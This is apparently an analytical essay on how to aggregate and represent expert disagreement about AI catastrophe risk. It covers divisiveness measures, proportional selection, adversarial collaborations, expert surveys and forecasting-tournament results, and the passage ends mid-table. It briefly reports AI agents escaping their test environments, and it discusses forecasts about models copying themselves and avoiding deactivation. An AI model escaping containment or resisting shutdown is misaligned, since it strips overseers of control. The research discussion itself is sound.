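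Morgan's first caution is that in some subjects, even people who know a great deal can't predict what will happen. He thinks this is more likely when outcomes depend more on how individuals and societies behave. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what companies, governments and users do. If neither camp on the example panel can predict that, the panel's estimates still show what informed people believe, but the minister should hesitate to treat 0.1% and 30% as the lowest and highest values X could have.

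## The case for marking disputed risks and reserving places for them

An organiser can represent disagreement in a short list, without a long report of everyone's answers. She can mark the risks on which the experts disagree, or set aside some places for risks that only a minority considers serious.

The argument for reserving a place for a disputed risk is that little is lost by giving up the last place on a list. Suppose the minister can now eliminate four of the example panel's five risks, with a million lives at stake in each. Majority comparison selects A, B, C and D. If X replaces D and the dismissive experts are right, she loses 4,000 lives on average, because D has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and X only 0.1%. If the alarmed experts are right, she saves 295,000 on average. She should therefore prefer the list with X if she gives the alarmed experts more than about a 1.3%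 chance of being right, compared with the 6.4% she needed to choose X over A.

### Two measures of disagreement

*Rank variance* is the average squared distance between the ranks that experts give a risk and its mean rank. Three members of the example panel rank X first and seven rank it fifth, so its mean rank is 3.8 and its variance is

0.3 × (1 − 3.8)² + 0.7 × (5 − 3.8)² = 3.36.

The highest possible variance with five risks is 4, reached when half the panel ranks a risk first and half ranks it last. A, B, C and D each have a variance of 0.21.

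*Divisiveness* measures how differently a risk ranks among groups of experts who disagree about it. Navarrete and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 to find the most divisive proposals in government programmes. To calculate it for X, the organiser first separates the experts who rank X above A from those who rank A above X. She works out X's Borda score within each group, as a share of the maximum, and takes the difference between the two. She then repeats this with B, C and D in place of A, and averages the four differences.

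X gets the maximum score from the three alarmed experts and zero from the other seven, whichever risk it is compared with. The two groups' scores always differ by 1, so X's divisiveness is 1, the highest possible value. For A, the comparisons with B, C and D don't split the panel and count as zero. In the comparison with X, the two groups give A scores of 1 and 0.75, a difference of 0.25. Averaged over the four comparisons, A's divisiveness is 0.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.06.

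This version ignores the size of the groups. Colley and colleagues let the organiser take size into account by multiplying each difference by

(4 × share ranking X higher × share ranking X lower)^α.

If α is 0, the multiplier is always 1 and size has no effect. If α is 1, an even split counts in full and a lopsided one counts for less.

| Experts alarmed about X | Rank variance | Divisiveness, α = 0 | Divisiveness, α = 1 |
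|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For X, the last column is always a quarter of the variance, so it adds no information. On this panel, the organiser has to decide whether the number of dissenters should matter at all.

### Why a small minority can disappear

The choice of measure matters most when few experts are alarmed. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compared the measures on an invented list of 15 items. They don't rescale divisiveness, so its maximum for that list is 14.

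| How people rank the item | Rank variance | Divisiveness, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half first, half last | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.31 | 14 |
| Every place equally common | 18.67 | 5.33 |

The third item has twice the variance of the second, although people might as well have ranked it at random. An organiser who marked the risks with the highest variance would therefore mark the third item before the second, where a small camp thinks everyone else has missed a catastrophe. On a panel of 272 experts, a camp of 5% is about 14 people. Divisiveness ranks the second item above the third, which is a good reason to prefer it for choosing which risks to mark.

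But when α is 0, a risk gets the same mark whether one eccentric or 14 specialists dissent. In an example from Colley and colleagues, nine of ten people rank issue b first and issue c last, and the tenth does the opposite. Both issues have a divisiveness of 1. Two other issues, each ranked second by half the group and fifth by the other half, score only 0.49. When α is 1, those two become the most divisive, scoring 0.41 against 0.36 for b and c.

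Issues b and c also get the same divisiveness score, although b has one sceptic and c has one believer. Anyone who publishes divisiveness scores should print the mean rank next to them.

Both measures can miss a large disagreement because they use only ranks. If seven experts gave X a 3% chance and three gave it 30%, all ten would rank it first, and its variance and divisiveness would both be zero. An organiser who has the probabilities should publish the spread of those probabilities instead.

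### Collecting and protecting the measure

Measuring divisiveness reliably takes a lot of data. Colley and colleagues deleted pairwise comparisons at random from simulated rankings and recalculated which issues were most divisive. With more than ten issues, deleting 10 to 20% of the comparisons was enough to lower the correlation between the new and original orders below 0.5. This is a problem for a panel whose members skip the risks they know little about, because skipping risks also removes comparisons.

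Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that an organiser can calculate both measures without full rankings, by asking people to pick the top item from sets of two and three. Pairs alone are not enough. With 24 risks, there are 276 pairs and 2,024 sets of three. To get ten answers for each, the organiser would have to put about 85 questions to each member of a 272-person panel.

Colley and colleagues also studied how outsiders could control the measure, since bots can join online forums that collect rankings. They added copies of the group's combined ranking, moving one chosen issue alternately to first and last place. In simulations with 100 people who ranked eight issues at random, adding about 35% more rankings made the least divisive issue the most divisive. It took more when people's rankings were similar.

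Sometimes one person can change the result alone. In another of their examples, one of four people moves an issue from third most divisive to first by misreporting her ranking. The example panel has the same weakness. If all ten experts ranked X last, any one of them could raise its divisiveness from 0 to 1 by moving it to the top. A sincere lone dissenter would have the same effect, so an organiser can't remove this weakness without also hiding her disagreement.

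### The OECD's list of ten

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures collected a measure of disagreement in its survey, the variance of each item's scores. Its staff sorted the items into four quadrants by importance and actionability. Important items were "policy opportunities" if governments could act on them and needed "heightened attention" if action looked difficult. The remaining items were "nice to haves" or "not high priority". An item's quadrant could hide a lot of disagreement that the variance would show.

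According to the OECD, members who saw the early results in September 2023 suggested repeating the survey later to see who had changed their mind, and discussing the high-variance items to find out why people disagreed. They also suggested the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of it. The earthquake committee wanted something similar from its experts. The OECD's staff replied that members would be able to check drafts for fairness.

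For the group's scenarios, staff drew on items that scored in the top 20% for importance and the top half for actionability. A filter like this tends to exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to reduce. Members had asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability didn't mean low priority.

The published list of risks had a different purpose. According to the OECD's record of the June 2024 meeting, the draft report "prioritises the top 10 most important items". If that means the ten with the highest average importance scores, a divisive risk needs a lot of support to make the list. For example, if a quarter of the group gives a risk a 2, "marginal importance", everyone else must give it a 10 for it to average 8, the OECD's score for an issue "among the most important".

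The OECD's *AI's potential futures* gives a short paragraph on each of the ten risks from this work, but no scores or variances. Loss of control has no entry of its own. The closest is "misaligned objectives", which is fourth. Its paragraph mentions "possible catastrophic consequences", but the example given is a recruitment tool that learns to repeat past discrimination. People worried about unfair hiring and people worried about catastrophe can both support that item, as they could with AXA's "AI and big data".

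The group remained divided over loss of control. Emerj, a company whose chief executive attended a meeting in November 2024, reports in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* that some participants there were concerned about it but most hesitated to make it a near-term priority. The OECD (2025) reports that participants at the same meeting asked for a clear process for handling internal disagreements and for publications that could reflect them. One expert proposed presenting the distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus.

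A measure of disagreement can draw attention to a risk like this only if the organisers publish it for the risks that missed the list as well as for those that made it. They also need to update it. In December 2026, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* described how AI agents from several companies had escaped their test environments, intensifying the debate about AI risks. These events make the members' suggestion of a repeat survey look stronger than it did in 2023.

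### Guaranteeing a minority a place

Marking a risk as disputed does not change which risks are on the list. The organiser can guarantee a minority a place by using *proportional selection*, which gives each group of experts a share of the list in proportion to its size. In the simplest form, each of the n experts nominates one risk, and the k risks with the most nominations go on the list.

Suppose g experts nominate X. X can miss the list only if k other risks each get at least g nominations, which would take k × g nominations from the remaining n − g experts. They don't have that many if

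g > n/(k + 1).

Any group of at least n/k experts meets this condition. With ten experts and four places, n/k is 2.5, so three experts can put X on the list whatever the other seven do. In a group of 65, roughly the size of the OECD's, seven members could be sure of one of ten places.

No rule can guarantee places to smaller groups than this. If any two experts out of ten could claim a place on a list of four risks, five pairs could claim places for five different risks.

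The guarantee becomes more valuable as the number of risks grows. If ten experts ranked 24 risks from most to least dangerous, with three putting X first, seven putting it last, and all agreeing on the order of the rest, Borda scoring would place X 17th. That would be too low for a top-ten list.

If each expert nominates only one risk, all seven dismissive experts would nominate A, leaving two of the four places empty. The organiser can fix this by asking for second and third choices and transferring surplus nominations to the next choice, as the single transferable vote does in elections. Three nominations secure a place here, so four of A's seven nominations go to B, and one of those four goes on to C. The list is then A, B, C and X. The procedure doesn't rank the four by danger, so the organiser needs another rule if she wants to put them in order.

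### When experts name several risks

Most organisers would rather let experts name several risks, since few people worry about only one. But this weakens the guarantee if the organisers just count how often each risk is named. If each of the n experts names t risks (no more than the number of places), the panel gives tn names in total, and X is sure of a place only if more than tn/(k + 1) experts name it. For ten experts and a list of four, the numbers are as follows.

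| Risks each expert names | Experts who must name X to guarantee its place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 |

These are worst cases, in which the other names are split evenly among just four rivals. In the Delphi study, the experts' top three concerns varied so much that a concern named by 21.6% of the panel could make the top five.

*Proportional approval voting* protects minorities better because it gives less weight to experts who already have a risk they named on the list. In a step-by-step version, an expert's support counts in full until one of her risks is listed, then for a half until a second is listed, then for a third, and so on. Suppose the seven dismissive experts name A, B, C and D, and the three alarmed experts name only X. A takes first place with 7 points and B takes second with 3.5. X takes third with 3 points, because C and D now have only 2.33 each.

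If the three alarmed experts also name A, which they consider the second most serious risk, A gets 10 points and a place on the list, and their support for X falls to 1.5. B, C and D take the remaining places, the last of them beating X by 1.75 to 1.5. The three still count as represented under the rule because they named A. When each expert can name several risks, proportional selection guarantees a large enough group a place for some risk it named, but not necessarily for the one that only its members have noticed.

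### One reviewer's vote in research funding

Some research funders go further and let a single reviewer secure a grant for a proposal. The Villum Experiment, run by Denmark's Villum Foundation, made its first awards in 2017. The foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive.

In the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each reviewer may also cast one "decisive vote" for a single proposal, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. The foundation's review form requires reviewers to explain the vote in writing and to use it with "great care".

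The wildcard works because the foundation awards many grants. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, an entry in a catalogue of reforms to research assessment, says the idea would be difficult to use where a panel can select only one candidate, as in hiring. It would be difficult for the same reason where a minister can eliminate only one risk. A ten-member panel with a list of four would also run out of places if five experts used their votes on different risks, so the organisers would need to require a second or third supporter for each risk.

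The foundation gave researchers at Aarhus University a grant to investigate the programme's effects, according to the university's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, a later Aarhus project on the foundation's grant recipients, reports that conventional funding conditions, such as unanimous peer review, detailed timelines and an established track record, seem to increase the scale, pace and impact of research, at least in the short term. But growing evidence suggests that they can also hamper some scientists' creativity. Since these conditions usually come together, the evidence can't show how much unanimity contributes.

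The Villum programme is therefore a precedent for giving one reviewer this power, but not evidence that reviewers use it well. Testing that would require comparing the projects that won a decisive vote with the ones they displaced. A funder can eventually do this, but a panel on loss of control may never be able to.

### Insistence and organised blocs

Any minority that is large enough gets a reserved place, so three experts who share a mistaken belief can claim one as easily as three who have found a real danger. Experts can also gain by being stubborn. Under proportional approval voting, the alarmed experts got X onto the list when they refused to name A, but X was left off when they candidly named A as well.

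Limiting everyone to one nomination removes the temptation to withhold a second name. A written explanation, as on the Villum form, also gives readers something to check. It won't stop a determined group, but it makes a careless nomination a little embarrassing.

Coordination is harder to deal with. Suppose the candidates include misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control in place of X, and the three alarmed experts each nominate a different one. All three risks may then miss out on a place, while a group that had agreed on one risk beforehand would have been sure of a place. Transferable nominations largely solve this. The organisers drop the risk with the fewest nominations and transfer its nominations to those experts' next choices, so the three nominations can end up on the same risk without a private agreement.

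Majorities can organise too. On a panel of 100 experts filling a list of ten risks, 60 who agree to name the same ten will fill the whole list if the organisers choose the risks named most often. If each expert instead has one transferable nomination, the 60 are guaranteed six places, and the other 40 are guaranteed four if they agree among themselves. Compared with majority rule, proportional selection therefore moves places from large blocs to small ones.

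Averaging probabilities can give a small bloc even more influence than nomination does. On a panel of 272, 18 alarmed experts were enough to put X first by averaging, while it would take 25 to guarantee X even a place on a list of ten by nomination. If anyone can sign up for the panel, as was true of part of the Delphi study's, 28 new members acting together could guarantee X that place. No method of counting would show whether they joined because they knew something or because somebody asked them to.

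## Whether the disagreement about AI catastrophe is error or a difference of worldview

At least one of the two groups on the example panel is badly wrong about X, and an organiser needs to know whether the experts' errors are independent or shared. If the errors are random and independent, combining many answers cancels most of them, as in the jury theorem. If the experts instead reason from two rival views of how AI will develop, everyone in a camp shares any error in its view, and recruiting more of them does not reduce that error.

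If the panel grew to 1,000 experts, split 300 to 700, the mean for X would still be 9.07%, with the usual 95% interval running from about 8.2% to 9.9%. That would be a precise estimate of the danger if the experts differed only by random error. But when they are split into two camps, the mean depends on the share of invited experts who are alarmed, and a larger panel only makes the estimate of that share more precise.

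A theorem by Robert Aumann narrows the possible causes of the disagreement. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know one another's conclusions and rationality, must arrive at the same probabilities. Experts who know each other's estimates and still disagree must therefore have started from different beliefs, reasoned imperfectly, or doubted one another's reasoning. The theorem doesn't identify which of these applies, and people rarely start from the same beliefs.

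Other evidence can help distinguish error from a difference of worldview. If experts disagree because some have missed an argument or misread the question, discussion should bring them together. Random error should also make their answers drift from one survey to the next and change with the wording. Differences of worldview should produce answers that stay stable over time and after discussion. They should also produce correlated opinions, so that knowing whether an expert thinks people can always switch AI systems off helps to predict whether she fears a catastrophe. None of these tests is conclusive, because people also converge to be agreeable and stick to an answer because they have already defended it.

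### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI.

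Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that suspicion in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The other 11 participants were "concerned" researchers, many of whom worked on AI safety. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

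The groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, and most of the sceptics also questioned specialists in AI risk. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

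| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. This overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

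Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement, because in a final survey each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. The notable exception was the concerned group's argument that humanity would survive only if many things went right, which the sceptics left out of their summaries. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

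The study can't show how stubborn experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to raise their estimate above 1% was no longer eligible as a sceptic. Small shifts are also common in other fields. Of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

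### Questions that might close the gap

The participants also looked for events that might bring their forecasts closer together by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe. The best question they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

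Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael gave it 22.9%. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and hardly change Blake's, which would widen the gap between them. A no would lower Yael's estimate to 19.4%. Weighting the two results by the geometric pool of their probabilities for a yes, about 22%, reduces the expected gap by only about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

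This is weaker evidence for a difference of worldview than it looks, because part of it follows from the rules of probability. Sceptics who expected to change their minds would already have done so. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that figure above 1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, if METR found those abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

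Each group would learn most from a change in other people's estimates. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster came to give extinction from AI at least a 5% chance. The concerned group would learn most from whether three of five named researchers who work on preventing misalignment halved their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably take such a shift as a sign that important new information had appeared. That is reasonable, but it also means that the judgements of people in the same camp lack the independence that the jury theorem requires.

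The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theory would. AI agents have recently escaped from their test environments, so asking the same 22 people again would test this better than relying on their predictions about themselves.

### Slow change or a sudden break

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

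The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would do at least one kind of severe damage within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40%. An organiser can therefore make a risk look much more or less divisive by changing the deadline and the threshold of harm. The closeness of these figures doesn't show agreement about extinction, because the question covered more outcomes as well as more time.

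Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* objected to calling that last difference a worldview. If the concerned group trusts such arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same, whatever kinds of argument the forecaster usually prefers. The first objection seems right to me as a demand for evidence,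 and the Forecasting Research Institute itself wants to know whether the difference would appear in debates on other subjects.

### Field's two clusters

Linked beliefs are another sign of a worldview. Field (2025) looked for them in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey in which 111 AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

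Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

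Field's clusters are made up of statements, which is weaker evidence of a difference in worldview than two separate groups of people would be. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A population spread evenly between the two views could produce the same pattern. Many respondents also agreed with statements from both clusters. Some 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth thought both.

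### Whether dismissive experts are uninformed

Field also asked how well respondents knew concepts from AI safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that capable agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak, at −0.23.

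The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 respondents were familiar with it, so the 15% represents four people. Safety researchers alone probably don't explain the gap. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, and none of the seven can have agreed with this one. Leaving them out would raise the 15% only to about 21%.

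Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, the dismissive answers on a panel are partly errors, and a good briefing should reduce them. But people who already fear AI have more reason to study the subject than people who find the fear silly. Similarly, people can reject astrology without learning its vocabulary, so a survey would find that those who knew least about it also believed in it least. The comparison is unfair if AI safety concepts are sound, but the correlation would look the same whether or not they are. The most concerned respondents may also lack relevant knowledge, since they knew slightly less about machine learning.

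An experiment can distinguish error from a difference of worldview better than a correlation can. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the shifts were too small to show that the texts had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and still put the risk at 0.12%, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their estimate. It could still explain the answer of an academic who has never thought much about the question.

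### Answers that change with the wording

The best evidence of error comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. It asked AI researchers about very bad outcomes in four ways.

| What researchers estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if human-level AI exists | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
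| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment at any time | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 19.4% | 10% |

The fourth outcome is one way the third could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. The first is the broadest and assumes that human-level AI exists, so its mean should probably be the highest, but it was the lowest. Each researcher answered only one of the last three questions, so had no chance to notice the inconsistency between them.

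The question format also affected the predicted dates. Some researchers named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

These wording effects are large enough that quoting a single figure can mislead, but they explain very little of the disagreement. The means for the three direct questions about extinction differ by at most 5 points, while the answers to each have a standard deviation of 22 to 26 points. Wording accounts for less than 1% of the total variation across those three questions.

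Adding more experts wouldn't remove this kind of error either. In 2022, the median for losing control had also been 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Because the error recurs with new respondents, it is shared among them, and an organiser can reduce it only by averaging answers to several wordings of the question.

Both medians stayed the same from 2022 to 2023, even though researchers came to expect human-level AI at least 13 years sooner. This would fit with views about danger resting on something more basic than the latest forecast. However, the surveys compare groups of respondents, and individual researchers may have changed their minds in opposite directions that cancelled out. Asking the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart, would measure their random error directly.

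### A public event at Harvard

Some people's views on AI risk change within an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, questioned Soares and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

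Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the "40–60%" option to "60–80%", but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
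| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which suggests that many opinions on the subject are weakly held. This doesn't show that their new estimates were more accurate. A persuasive sceptic might have moved them 12 points the other way, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the event was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023.

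Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between people's familiarity with the subject and their estimates before the event. This doesn't fit the idea that knowledge of the subject produces concern, although a link would be hard to detect in an audience of mostly worried people. Eight of ten self-described experts didn't change their estimates at all.

### How much each explanation can claim

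Among people who have studied the subject closely, most of the disagreement looks like a difference of worldview. In the adversarial collaboration, discussion closed at most a fifth of the gap between the medians, and probably less. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also remained divided after three rounds. Among experts who have given catastrophe little thought, error probably accounts for much more of the disagreement, though nobody has measured how much.

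How to treat a difference of worldview depends on what it is about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates the opposing views into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. An organiser can settle definitions before the first round, and research may settle some of the facts. But disagreements about causes will probably last until someone builds the systems in question, and averaging moral views doesn't bring an estimate closer to the true probability.

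Different rules suit different stages of combining the judgements. Averaging makes sense within a camp, and over several wordings of a question, because some of the variation there is probably noise. Between camps, the number of experts on each side is weak evidence of who is right, yet majority comparison, Borda scoring, the median and an equally weighted linear pool all depend on that number.

The mean of the 22 final answers in the adversarial collaboration is about 12%. The median is 2.2%, halfway between the highest answer among the sceptics and the lowest in the concerned group. Both figures depend on the decision to recruit 11 people from each side. With seven sceptics for every three concerned participants, and the same average in each group, the mean would have been about 7.5%.

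A linear pool is still useful if its weights represent how much a decision-maker trusts each camp. Otherwise, the evidence favours publishing each camp's estimate separately and reserving a place on any short list for a risk that only one camp takes seriously. An organiser who doesn't know whether the disagreement comes from error or a difference of worldview can ask her panel the same question in two wordings, let the experts discuss it, and ask again. If their answers converge and their reasons are good, she can average the answers with more confidence.

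## Whether past forecasting accuracy shows whom to trust on AI catastrophe

An organiser who can't settle a dispute by argument may ask which side has forecast more accurately in the past. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade each other, allows that comparison. Its organisers, at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well hold distinctive views about the next century.

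### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. They first forecast individually, then worked in teams that wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. They could revise their forecasts over four stages.

Organisers can hardly reward accuracy on a question that resolves in 2100, as they can on one that resolves in two years. For dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and score higher for doing so accurately. They also offered prizes for good written reasons, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

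A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
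| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. If these scores track accuracy, the low estimates deserve more weight. But reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others think, so it would also reward a mistake that most of them share. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

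Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. These participants' long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range ones were not. Karger and colleagues think people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. That explanation could also apply to confident sceptics, since they won't face an embarrassing result before 2100 either.

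### AI's place among other dangers

AI's rank among the risks depends on which group's forecasts are used. The next table adds nuclear forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and pathogen forecasts from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* All figures are medians for 2100, and the experts on each danger are specialists in it.

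| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters rank nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, and AI as the second most likely. Experts rank AI first and nuclear weapons second. Both groups rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction. A minister deciding which risk to prioritise therefore doesn't need to choose between the groups if her concern is extinction, but she does if it is catastrophe.

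The superforecasters' median forecast for the chance of catastrophe is 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, while the experts' medians are 12% and 8%. Suppose someone treats these medians as the groups' forecasts and takes a weighted average of them. AI then ranks as the greater risk if the experts get more than about 32% of the weight.

The experts' columns combine the answers of about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and seven biorisk experts. Each group rated its own field, a weakness the Delphi study shared, so the columns don't represent any one person's ranking. Readers can also lose track of which group a figure came from. For example, Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the tournament gave "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

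The groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons more than AI only when they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending. Hadshar explains the difference by saying that they thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they considered nuclear catastrophe more likely.

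### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant.

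Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. So for these questions, an organiser would have gained much more accuracy by combining the forecasts than by picking the better group.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The scores are therefore limited evidence about catastrophe, because when predicting no change does well, they can't show which forecasters would notice a change coming.

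Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants, as Cooke's method would, therefore gives no clear reason to rank AI risk higher or lower.

A weak correlation could still exist. Even with scores for all 169 participants, it would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and luck on the 38 questions would make any real correlation look weaker.

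### Forecasts of AI progress

The groups are no longer equally accurate when the comparison is limited to AI. The institute looked at scores on three tests of language models and at gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The percentages are the probabilities that each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
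|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
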